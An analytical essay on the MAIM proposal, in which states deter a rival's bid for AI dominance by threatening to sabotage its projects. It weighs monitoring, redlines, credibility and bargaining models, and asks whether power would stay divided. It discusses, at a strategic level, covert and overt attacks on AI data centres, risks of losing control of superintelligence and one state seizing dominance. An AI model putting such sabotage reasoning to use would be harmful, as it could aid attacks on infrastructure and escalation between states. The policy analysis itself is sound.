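# Would mutual AI sabotage deterrence keep power divided among states?

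## What the sabotage proposal says and three ways it could end

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete in artificial intelligence. The argument is that a state would not try to seize dominance through AI if it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea in a paper on AI and national security, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, when the paper came out. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

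Critics have mostly asked whether states could carry out such a threat and whether it would start a war. Even if deterrence worked, the world could still end up with one power instead of several, because a state can escape conquest for a generation and still become insignificant.

### From a rival's superintelligence to the threat of sabotage

The proposal defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research and AI research itself. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name missile defence, drones and destructive cyberweapons as fields in which the owner of such a system might pull ahead. They worry more about pace than about any one weapon, because the owner could field the next breakthrough while its rivals were still trying to copy the last.

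Nuclear weapons might not protect those rivals. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which submarines and mobile launchers provide because they are hard to find. Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), in the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, say AI might undermine that ability by making submarines detectable, tracking the launchers or helping to design a good missile shield. The 2025 paper calls the extreme case a strategic monopoly, in which one state could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. It also allows for "subnuclear dominance", superiority below the nuclear threshold. That milder possibility matters because some analysts doubt the extreme one. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks dozens of warheads would probably survive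 even a very clever attempt to disable an arsenal.

The quickest route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In the podcast, Hendrycks imagines a company with about 200 researchers. Once one AI system can do world-class AI research, the company runs 100,000 copies of it, each at 100 times human speed. That is the labour of ten million researchers, or 50,000 times the original staff, though diminishing returns and a shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the figure. A state that is a few months ahead of a rival when it begins a recursion might be years ahead in progress by the time the rival begins its own. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most projections put the time between the start of a recursion and superintelligence at months to years, which they consider long enough for rivals to notice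 and act.

Suppose that a rival does start one. Every state is in danger if its makers lose control of the resulting system, and if they keep control, they hold power that nobody else can resist. Other governments are threatened either way, so they don't need to work out first whether the rival's engineers can keep the system obedient. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article that accompanied the paper, applies this reasoning to an imagined Chinese project and concludes that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks against it. Promises of peaceful use would not help much either, and Hendrycks and Khoja observe that Russia would take little comfort from an American one.

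The sabotage argument depends heavily on the size of the lead, because a controlled superintelligence threatens everyone else only if they are far behind. Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week early would not in itself make a country supreme, since supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. The 2025 paper describes superpowers refusing to accept a large disadvantage. Its argument doesn't cover a disadvantage that is small or grows slowly, and this omission matters a great deal in the long run.

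For deterrence to work, the threatened states must also be able to act, and according to the proposal, they can for now. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies remarkably lax, and they judge the supply chain for the best chips so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it would otherwise use to get ahead. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks argues that a developer could not keep such a project secret, because satellites would detect the construction site and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

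Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack, and they arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder:

- Espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and how far along the work is.
- Covert sabotage, which degrades the rival's work without an open confrontation.
- Overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them.
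- Physical strikes on data centres. The authors treat these as a last resort, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview.
- Wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The expected result is restraint. A government considering a bid for dominance has to weigh the prize by its chance of succeeding, and sabotage that is cheap and hard to block pushes that chance towards zero. The bid would still be expensive and risk war. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), mutual deterrence therefore slows both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime called "Threat of Sabotage" and points out that the threat alone may be enough, since countries may restrain themselves to avoid provoking others.

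MAIM differs from MAD in that a state sabotages a rival's project before the danger is complete, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja infer that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible, because the prospect of losing the project is itself the deterrent. They also soften the original claim, arguing that if a state raced at all costs, escalating interference would still push it away from the riskiest methods, force it to spend on protection and reveal its intentions. On this argument, sabotage would slow a bid for dominance, but the bid may still succeed.

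Critics dispute nearly every step of this argument. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is about how hard it is to monitor a rival's progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr argues that the basic threat is not credible.

### Where the authors expect it to lead

Deterrence through MAIM is one part of a plan called the "Multipolar Strategy". Another part is nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The plan also includes competitiveness, through investment in domestic chip-making, secure supply chains and military technology. Hendrycks presented the plan as an alternative to a "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which the United States would widen its lead, build superintelligence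 first and then tell other countries what to do.

If the plan works, its immediate effect is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. The paper describes this regime as "not meant to persist for decades", and Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that it should hold for "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. States would check that rivals keep to agreed limits, for instance by confirming the location of AI chips or by inspecting data centres with the help of AI. These checks would gradually supplement spying and sabotage as the basis of the regime. Hendrycks and Khoja think that deterrence itself largely pushes states towards verification, because governments will not rush to build inspection systems without a strong reason, and wary rivals will not sign a halt to development that nobody can enforce.

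After that, a recursion happens after all. Ideally, according to the paper, it would be slow and jointly supervised, and states would negotiate how to divide the benefits. In the podcast, Hendrycks said that states would forestall a recursion unless it came with clear benefit-sharing or some more multilateral arrangement, and that such a recursion would come "much later". The paper therefore objects to one state building superintelligence alone, ahead of everyone else and on its own terms, but it doesn't propose a permanent ban.

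This makes the outcome depend heavily on the negotiation at the end. Each state would bring whatever leverage it still had, such as chips, economic weight and the ability to wreck a rival's project. Nothing in the plan prevents a state that entered the standoff as a near-equal from leaving it much weaker than its rivals. Hendrycks expects states to go on competing in robotics, AI chips and drones, and the 2025 paper also leaves room for states to compete for relative power as long as they don't seek a monopoly. The TIME article goes further, listing "maintain strategic advantage" among MAIM's purposes, alongside stronger American controls on chip exports. "Multipolar" here therefore means only that no state has a monopoly, and power could still be divided very unequally.

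### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, separates two claims that readers of the proposal often treat as one. Descriptive MAIM is the forecast that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep any state from developing superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that states maintain such a regime and make it more stable. In practice, that means preserving mutual vulnerability, in which each side can badly damage what the other values and neither can prevent it.

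"Superintelligence Strategy" presents MAIM as both a current condition and a future possibility. Its abstract says MAIM "already describes" the situation of the AI superpowers, but elsewhere the paper says it "may soon exist". In TIME, the authors wrote that they expect it to become the default once nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks told his interviewer that he was describing where the world might be later, and was not claiming that China was talking in these terms. The claim that MAIM may emerge later is easier to defend than the one in the abstract, but harder to test, since a lack of sabotage today would not count against it.

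Delaney sees about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Each step is fairly plausible, but the chance of all three is roughly 25 per cent. He presents these figures as his own judgements. The forecast requires a delay of only six months, so even if it came true, the United States could achieve the same dominance half a year later.

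The recommendation asks governments not to harden their AI projects (by burying, dispersing, concealing or better securing them) so much that a rival could think they are preparing a bid for power. Hendrycks even advised against trying to secure American AI companies against a superpower's spies, arguing that it would take many years, drive out much of the workforce and make matters less stable. The recommendation also asks governments to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on the power supply does not black out homes and hospitals, to tell rivals which steps would bring which response, and to accept inspection. Deliberate exposure has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences.

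A reader can accept the forecast that states will sabotage one another's AI projects and still reject the advice to build a deterrence regime around it. Delaney lists what someone who expected sabotage but preferred an American race would do: harden data centres, invest in training that runs across many sites and commit to severe retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that if states are going to sabotage one another anyway, clear escalation ladders and verification turn "unstructured preemption" into deterrence. Mazarr rejects both the forecast and the advice. He wants the United States and China to pledge not to preempt each other's AI progress, and he wants AI infrastructure and society to become more resilient. If governments adopted his whole programme, they would remove the vulnerability to sabotage that MAIM depends on.

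### Survival, veto and share

Deterrence could protect a state's survival, its veto (the power to block a rival's project), or its share of world power and resources. People debating MAIM switch between these with little notice. The case for MAIM starts from a fear for survival, and the regime operates through vetoes. Whether it protects shares is a separate question.

Delaney's first premise shows how easily a government's fall can be grouped with a country's relative decline. He counts China as near-totally disempowered if the Communist Party has fallen or if China is no longer a great power. A government that falls to a foreign superintelligence has not survived, but a country can stop being a great power by growing more slowly than others for long enough, without any superintelligence or military threat.

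A state could also have a formidable veto despite having only a minor AI industry. The TIME article says Vladimir Putin has little chance of obtaining superintelligence first, but predicts that he will threaten sabotage anyway. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

A state could survive and keep its veto while losing much of its share of world output. In an invented example, two states produce all of a small world's output, 60 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B. Both have nuclear weapons, each can disable the other's data centres, and neither attempts a recursion. But A has better chips and more robots, and its output grows by 8 per cent a year while B's grows by 2 per cent. After twenty years, B's share has fallen to about 17.5 per cent, though A has done nothing that MAIM forbids. Nobody has invaded B, its government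 stands, and it could still wreck a recursion in A. It is also nearly 50 per cent richer than it was.

B's veto may begin to weaken along with its share, because A now produces almost five times as much as B and can afford protection that it could not afford before. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in a thousand incremental steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers a chance of absolute hegemony. He finds this reassuring, since a gradual shift gives nobody a clear reason to start a war. It is less reassuring for a trailing state's share, because a lead that grows in small steps may never cross a redline, which is an activity that a state has stated or implied will provoke a response.

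### Three candidate outcomes

If states keep their shares of power, the world settles into a stable multipolar division, in which several states hold substantial power for a long time and none gains by trying to overturn the arrangement. The proposal's slow, jointly supervised recursion would be one way to get there. Delaney's scenario in which "MAIM succeeds" is close to this, with a peaceful agreement, a lengthy joint slowdown and a future shared by the United States and China.

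Under delayed dominance, deterrence works for a while and then one state takes over. It might break out in secret, or it might outgrow the others until their threats no longer deter it, as A was starting to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. A ten-year delay would change little about the eventual division of power except its date, but it could still be very valuable, especially if researchers used the time to learn how to control powerful AI systems.

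In a precarious standoff, fear may keep power divided for years, but states are always tempted to break out or strike first. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side scrutinises the other's AI work so intensely that misperception becomes likely. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a nation with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best systems, though they blame this danger on the race for superintelligence and not on MAIM.

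These outcomes would leave different traces.

| What to watch | Shares preserved | Dominance delayed | Precarious standoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading state's margin in chips, output and weapons | Roughly steady, or within limits that others accept | Widens year after year, or jumps after a breakout | May hold steady, but no state trusts it to |
| Trailing states' ability to sabotage | Lasts, or gives way to inspection that they trust | Shrinks as the leading state hardens or hides its projects | Lasts, but depends more and more on physical strikes |
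| Attacks and crises | Rare, and becoming rarer | Possibly rare until shortly before the end | Frequent, with little warning |
| Agreements | Survive shifts in relative strength | Few, or on terms that drift towards the leading state | Partial, with redlines still in dispute |

Ten years without a maiming attack would fit two of the outcomes in this table equally well, a stable division of power and delayed dominance. An observer would learn more from how far ahead the leading state is and how much the trailing states can still interfere.

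The outcomes can also follow one another. Delaney leaves open whether a MAIM regime would last for years or decades, or end when some country attempts a secret breakout, and he thinks the answer depends crucially on verification. *Against racing to AGI* describes how better security could destabilise the regime. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert interference, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent, and a fairly calm arrangement would become dangerously unstable. The arrangement can also become more stable, because states can improve their ability to monitor and disrupt rival projects, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* emphasises. A standoff that frightened both sides badly enough might lead to the inspections that a settlement needs. If it lasted long enough without them, the leading state might become too strong for the threat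 to deter it.

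## Strategic arguments about whether the threat would hold

A trailing state keeps its veto only if its rival believes that sabotage will follow a bid for dominance and that the sabotage will work. Nobody has seen a MAIM regime run its course, so critics and defenders mostly argue about what deterrence requires and whether states could meet those requirements with AI. David Abecassis gives the fullest list in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. On his account, deterrence needs seven things:

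- A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the redline.
- Its rivals can monitor the redline.
- They can communicate it clearly.
- They are believably able to carry out the threat.
- They are believably willing to carry it out.
- The threatened cost outweighs what the other side stands to gain.
- The other side responds to costs and benefits at all.

He thinks MAIM in its original form struggles with most of these. A regime that lacks one of them might never deter anyone, might work for some years and then fail, or might keep working while both sides stay close to war. This section assumes for now that AI projects will remain as large, visible and fragile as they are today, though hardening and dispersed training could change that.

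### Seeing what a rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, worries about two errors. In the first, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory is using a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone reacts. In the second, the spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project, and China retaliates.

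Arnold thinks both errors are likely because the proposal relies on things that are easy to count, such as computing power, chips and data centres. New algorithms, new architectures and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company built with far less infrastructure than its American rivals used and released in January 2025. The model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and the Trump administrations. The number of laboratories also makes monitoring harder, and a government might spread false information to make its own programme look backward. Spying adds another risk, because an agency that can watch a rival's laboratory can usually steal from it too, and the rival cannot know which it intends.

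If a state misses a real breakthrough, the regime ends, probably with one dominant power, whereas a false alarm leaves the regime standing but leads to an unnecessary attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a rival secretly starts a recursion, and that an intelligence service detects nine out of ten of these but raises a false alarm in one out of ten harmless years. About 85 per cent of its alarms would then be false. Over twenty years, it would have roughly an 87 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm and a 4 per cent chance of missing a real recursion.

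Governments would fear missing a rival's breakthrough more than raising a false alarm, though. A state that missed one could lose everything, so it has reason to act on weaker evidence, which means more false alarms. Arnold describes how this could reinforce itself. Each side suspects that the other will attack it once it seems close to superintelligence, so each is tempted to attack first. On these assumptions, poor observation is more likely to make the standoff dangerous than to end it quickly.

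Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence could cause premature attacks, but they also blame these on the race for superintelligence, which MAIM would at least temper with inspections and talks. This is a reasonable answer for someone choosing between policies, but it does much less to show that the regime would last, since a false alarm does the same damage whatever its underlying cause.

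The proposal's other answer is that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would be threatening to punish a violation that it cannot detect without those inspections. Otherwise, he thinks, it would have to threaten things that have no clear connection with dangerous AI, which its rival would have good reason to resist as blackmail. The argument may be less circular than he suggests, because states can already see large construction sites from orbit and could start with rough demands about those. But they would learn little from this about what the computers inside were doing.

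### Redlines that a rival approaches slowly or crosses quickly

Even a well-informed government would have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could advance by "salami slicing", taking steps each too small to justify an attack. For example, a laboratory might hand 60 per cent of its research to AI systems one year and 70 per cent the next. A rival that had tolerated 60 per cent would struggle to explain why it was attacking data centres over 70 per cent.

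Abecassis adds that states cannot easily separate the progress they want to forbid from the progress they want to allow. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Even developers fail to predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training run. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside the developer.

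The proposal's redline is an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. A commenter defending the proposal beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article says this activity deserves special treatment because it is an application of AI, which spies can look for, whereas a level of capability is much harder to define. A recursion also lengthens a lead. If the leading state's research becomes ten times as fast, a six-month gap amounts to five years of progress at the old pace.

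The defender also counts the theft of a rival's AI model as a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would increase a trailing state's share of power more than sabotage would, because it advances the thief as well as depriving the leader of an advantage. But Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models, because it has less computing power to run them.

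A recursion could also go too fast for anyone to stop. Abecassis finds this plausible, and he thinks that waiting to react until automated researchers are deployed leaves almost no margin for error in any case. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days. The months to years that Hendrycks and Khoja describe would give rivals much more time. Delaney argues that China may be caught unawares if progress is too fast, but that the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if progress is too slow. MAIM works best between these extremes, when a recursion is dangerous enough to provoke an attack and slow enough to permit one.

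The speed of a recursion therefore affects how the regime would end. If a recursion took days, deterrence would collapse the first time somebody tried one. If progress were gradual, the leading state could pull ahead over decades without crossing the threshold for sabotage, and deterrence would never visibly fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact redline. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also restrain people without defining every case. Delaney similarly argues that Russia behaves more cautiously because it doesn't know exactly what one of its jets or drones would have to do before a NATO country shot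 it down.

These examples are good evidence that vague threats can prevent flagrant acts, but weaker evidence that they can prevent gradual ones. A blackout is obvious to everyone, and an aircraft has either crossed a border or it hasn't, but a laboratory that replaces its last human researchers with AI causes no public harm that day. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that states could keep explaining what they will not tolerate, and use minor sabotage to convey the message if talks failed. This might work, but it would involve some real attacks.

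Abecassis would prefer an earlier redline, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. States could monitor these more easily and would have longer to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect that better inspections could support earlier redlines with wider safety margins. Abecassis acknowledges that such limits would delay some of the benefits of AI. They would also come closer to protecting each state's share of power than a ban on recursion does, since a state barred from accumulating chips has fewer ways to outgrow its rivals. A leading state would therefore have more to lose by accepting them.

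### Whether anyone would dare to attack

A government could see a rival cross the redline and still do nothing. Wildeford and Delaney argue that states can deter maiming attacks. The United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Missiles would be riskier than hacking, and Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead.

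Critics at RAND doubt that states could carry out the threat, let alone that they would. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary published eight days after the proposal, raised several objections that later critics developed. Mazarr has since restated their view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A saboteur may not need to hit that many, because disabling a few of the largest facilities could cause a serious delay. It is unclear how long the delay would last, since a wealthy state could rebuild or move the work elsewhere.

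Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They dispute that sabotage is aggression, a word they think fits a bid for total dominance much better. The lower rungs of the escalation ladder require no change in attitudes, because intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology.

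Covert sabotage seems to be the most believable threat because it is less likely to start a war, especially if the victim can't prove who did it. But it is a poor way to send a warning. If engineers mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, their government learns nothing about its rival's resolve, and if they recognise it but can't trace it, the government doesn't know whose demands to meet. Anonymous attacks may still discourage a project, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to show that a line has been crossed, which is hard to do in secret.

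A state that wanted to send a clearer signal would have to attack more openly, which would make its threat both more credible and more dangerous. If fear of retaliation limits a trailing state to minor interference, the leading state continues somewhat more slowly and probably still becomes dominant, only later. A trailing state that shows it really will escalate may stop the project, but it also brings the two countries much closer to war.

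Whether the threat works also depends on how the attacker handles its own AI projects. Delaney argues that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. It would be more willing to back down if China also agreed to slow down, because Americans could get most of what they want in a world where both countries survive as major powers. So a lasting regime probably requires both the saboteur and the state it threatens to hold back.

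Timing weakens the threat further. Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could prevent the attack. A trailing state that waits for certainty might therefore lose its chance to attack, but if it acts early, it has to rely on the uncertain evidence that worries Arnold.

### What a sabotaged state loses

Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because an attack would take away only what the state would give up by complying. Rehman and colleagues write that "halting one's AI development would entail essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack.

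A little algebra shows how far this objection goes. Let *G* be the value of achieving dominance, *p* the chance that a bid succeeds despite sabotage, *K* the cost of making the bid, and *L* any extra harm that rivals inflict when they stop it. If a state gains and loses nothing by holding back, it will do so when

*pG* < *K* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

On the reading that Rehman and colleagues criticise, *L* is zero, so the state loses only its investment. If dominance were worth 100 times the cost of the bid, sabotage would have to push the chance of success below 1 per cent to deter the state. If rivals also threatened harm worth 50 times the cost of the bid, the state would hold back even if its chance of success were as high as 33 per cent.

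Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion using the standard distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial persuades a state that its action will fail, while punishment persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. Strategists often consider denial more stable, but Abecassis doubts that sabotage can deny superintelligence to anyone. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference, and they can go back to an earlier saved version. Attackers would find it hard to reach enough of the hardware physically. If sabotage can only cause delay, he argues, a threat strong enough to outweigh the prospect of world dominance would have to include attacks on targets other than AI, or even general hostilities.

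Hendrycks and Khoja's point about a state that races at all costs fits the same inequality, since they expect MAIM to increase *K* and reduce *p*. They also believe that a state that anticipated this would not race. Abecassis allows that they could be right about cautious governments. A near-certain loss of an enormous investment might deter leaders even if the possible prize were vast, because leaders do not simply calculate averages. But leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake may accept risks they would normally refuse.

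A post on the forum LessWrong, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, goes further and calls MAIM "demonstrably false" because it does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Given the inequality, this claim seems too strong. If sabotage is reliable enough, or the extra harm great enough, neither state gains by starting a recursion while the other holds back. It is not known whether the real values satisfy the inequality.

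The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back. That is true only if its rival holds back too, and a rising state cannot easily assure others that it won't use its strength later. A government that expects its rival to break out regardless may prefer a poor chance of winning the race to none. Weak punishment could therefore prevent the regime from forming, although it seems more likely to produce a slower race in which each side interferes with the other and one eventually wins.

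### Pre-emption and the passage of time

Hendrycks and Khoja think many of these criticisms judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, when it works by pre-emption. They compare it to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and its victim doesn't need to identify it. This considerably weakens two of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, that AI attacks are hard to attribute and that retaliation after one is uncertain.

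This answer creates a different problem if the regime has to last. A threat of retaliation can work for decades without anyone carrying it out, because a government that sees even a modest chance of losing its cities will probably not attack. A threat of pre-emption also deters some attempts, but whenever a state does make a serious attempt, the sabotage has to succeed. The table gives the chance that rivals stop every attempt, assuming that each attempt has the same independent chance of being stopped.

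| Chance of stopping one attempt | Stops all of 2 attempts | Stops all of 10 | Stops all of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

If states expected sabotage to work, they would make few attempts, and the regime might last a long time on its reputation. But if sabotage only delayed a project, a single determined state could keep trying and have to be sabotaged many times. If each attack caused a six-month delay, which is the length Delaney's forecast requires, it would take about twenty successful attacks to hold back for ten years a project that was otherwise ready to succeed. The figures are only an illustration, but they show that sabotage that reliably causes some delay may be a poor way to preserve a balance of power indefinitely.

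The two systems also differ in what happens when deterrence fails. Both sides can expect devastation if nuclear deterrence breaks down, but if pre-emption fails once and the leading state keeps control of its AI, that state may come to dominate all the others. Nuclear rivals therefore both want deterrence to hold, while a confident AI developer has some reason to hope it fails. The risk of losing control of superintelligence weakens that reason, but only for a government that takes the risk seriously.

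Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike. Under MAIM, both sides would be constantly ready to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues prefer to make attacks futile. For example, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

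Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that they need pre-emption to hold only for some years, and a regime's odds in the table are much better with two attempts than with twenty. But then the argument for MAIM, even if it succeeds, covers only a transition, and the long-run division of power would depend on the system that came next.

### What a more stable version would require

The most systematic account of that transition comes from two other MIRI researchers, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they compare a "Threat of Sabotage" regime with three other futures: a coordinated global halt, an American national project to win the race, and continued light regulation. They describe the sabotage regime's stability as ambiguous. They rate its risk of war as high, its risks of losing control of AI and of harmful lock-in as medium, and its risk of misuse as low. They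 rate the American national project's risk of war as equally high and its risk of lock-in as higher. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and the ratings are their own judgements, which they offer with considerable uncertainty.

Their main condition is that states can detect and stop a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If a rival needs three months to notice a violation and two more to disrupt it, a breakout time of four months is too short, however willing the rival is to attack. States can improve the odds by watching one another more closely, getting better at sabotage or slowing breakout.

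States have accepted closer observation before. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, for example, countries allowed reconnaissance flights over their territory. To slow breakout, states could dismantle data centres and chip factories, much as the signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty destroyed some of their warships. Barnett and Scher warn that this may not be enough if AI systems that can automate AI research already exist, because a country could then break out quickly even with limited computing power. States might have to delete those systems as well, and verifying that every copy was gone looks difficult.

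AI companies would also have to protect their models well enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not so well that rival governments could not monitor or sabotage them. The escalation ladder should have no large jumps in severity, so that a government with a minor grievance can make a minor response, and both sides should know how to de-escalate. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage can work repeatedly. The victim may learn from each attack how to block the next, and if a saboteur ran out of methods, the regime would be unstable in the long run.

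With enough monitoring and hardware limits, the sabotage regime would resemble the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher prefer, an agreed system for halting dangerous AI work. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for roughly the same outcome. Both pairs think that stability would come increasingly from agreement, though they differ on how much the threat of sabotage would help states reach it. Barnett and Scher caution that the United States and China might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons, even if they could somehow guarantee that neither would seek a decisive military advantage over the other.

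### Where argument runs out

The two sides agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. Nearly everyone accepts that states would fear a rival's superintelligence, that current AI projects are vulnerable, and that better monitoring would help. They disagree about quantities, such as how long a recursion would last, how much delay an attack would cause and how much risk a frightened government would accept. Small differences in these judgements can greatly change the overall estimate. Delaney's three probabilities multiply to about 25 per cent, but putting each at 80 per cent would give 51 per cent, and putting each at 50 per cent would give less than 13. We cannot determine which estimate is right by reasoning about deterrence in general.

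The critics also have not shown how successful deterrence would affect shares of power. Wildeford and Delaney write that accepting MAIM would mean "locking in the current balance of power" and giving up a chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. They describe this as a drawback for the United States, but a trailing state would welcome it. Their objections, though, concern whether rivals could stop a bid for dominance, and stopping one would not by itself keep the balance fixed. The debate over redlines and credible threats leaves open whether trailing states would fight, bargain or slowly lose ground as the leading state outgrew them.

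## Bargaining models of a rising and a declining state

A trailing state that sees its power declining can fight, sabotage, bargain or accept the decline. Formal models of war show which of these would suit a state that weighs losses against gains, and how its choice depends on the speed of its decline. Nobody has measured the quantities in these models for a rivalry over AI, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the logic.

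### Why a declining state might fight

War is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides want. If two states agree on each side's chance of winning, they could divide what they are disputing roughly in proportion to those chances and avoid the destruction. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. Both would do better with a split of about 80 to 20 than with a war.

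Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives two main reasons why rational states might still fail to reach such a deal. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain later. A rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, and its declining rival would like to accept. But as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state became dominant.

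In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. A state may therefore fight over its share of power even when its survival is not in question. Fearon gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made war more likely in combination with other causes, but doubts that it produced the war alone.

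The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in to larger demands, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to attack now. MAIM can be understood as an attempt to supply this commitment, because trailing states warn the leader that they will sabotage a bid for dominance whenever it comes.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalises the argument. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the rising and declining states could each secure by force, *B* the value of everything they have to divide, now and later, and *d* the weight that they give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining breaks down when

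*dM*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

The left side is how much strength the rising state gains in one period, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. If the left side is larger, the rising state cannot credibly offer its rival enough to keep the peace.

Powell shows that the same mechanism explains wars that begin because striking first gives a large advantage. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift of power. In Fearon's version, no peaceful division can hold if attacking first raises a state's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon thinks such cases are rare, and that a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle. This more common effect fits the precarious standoff better than it fits an immediate war.

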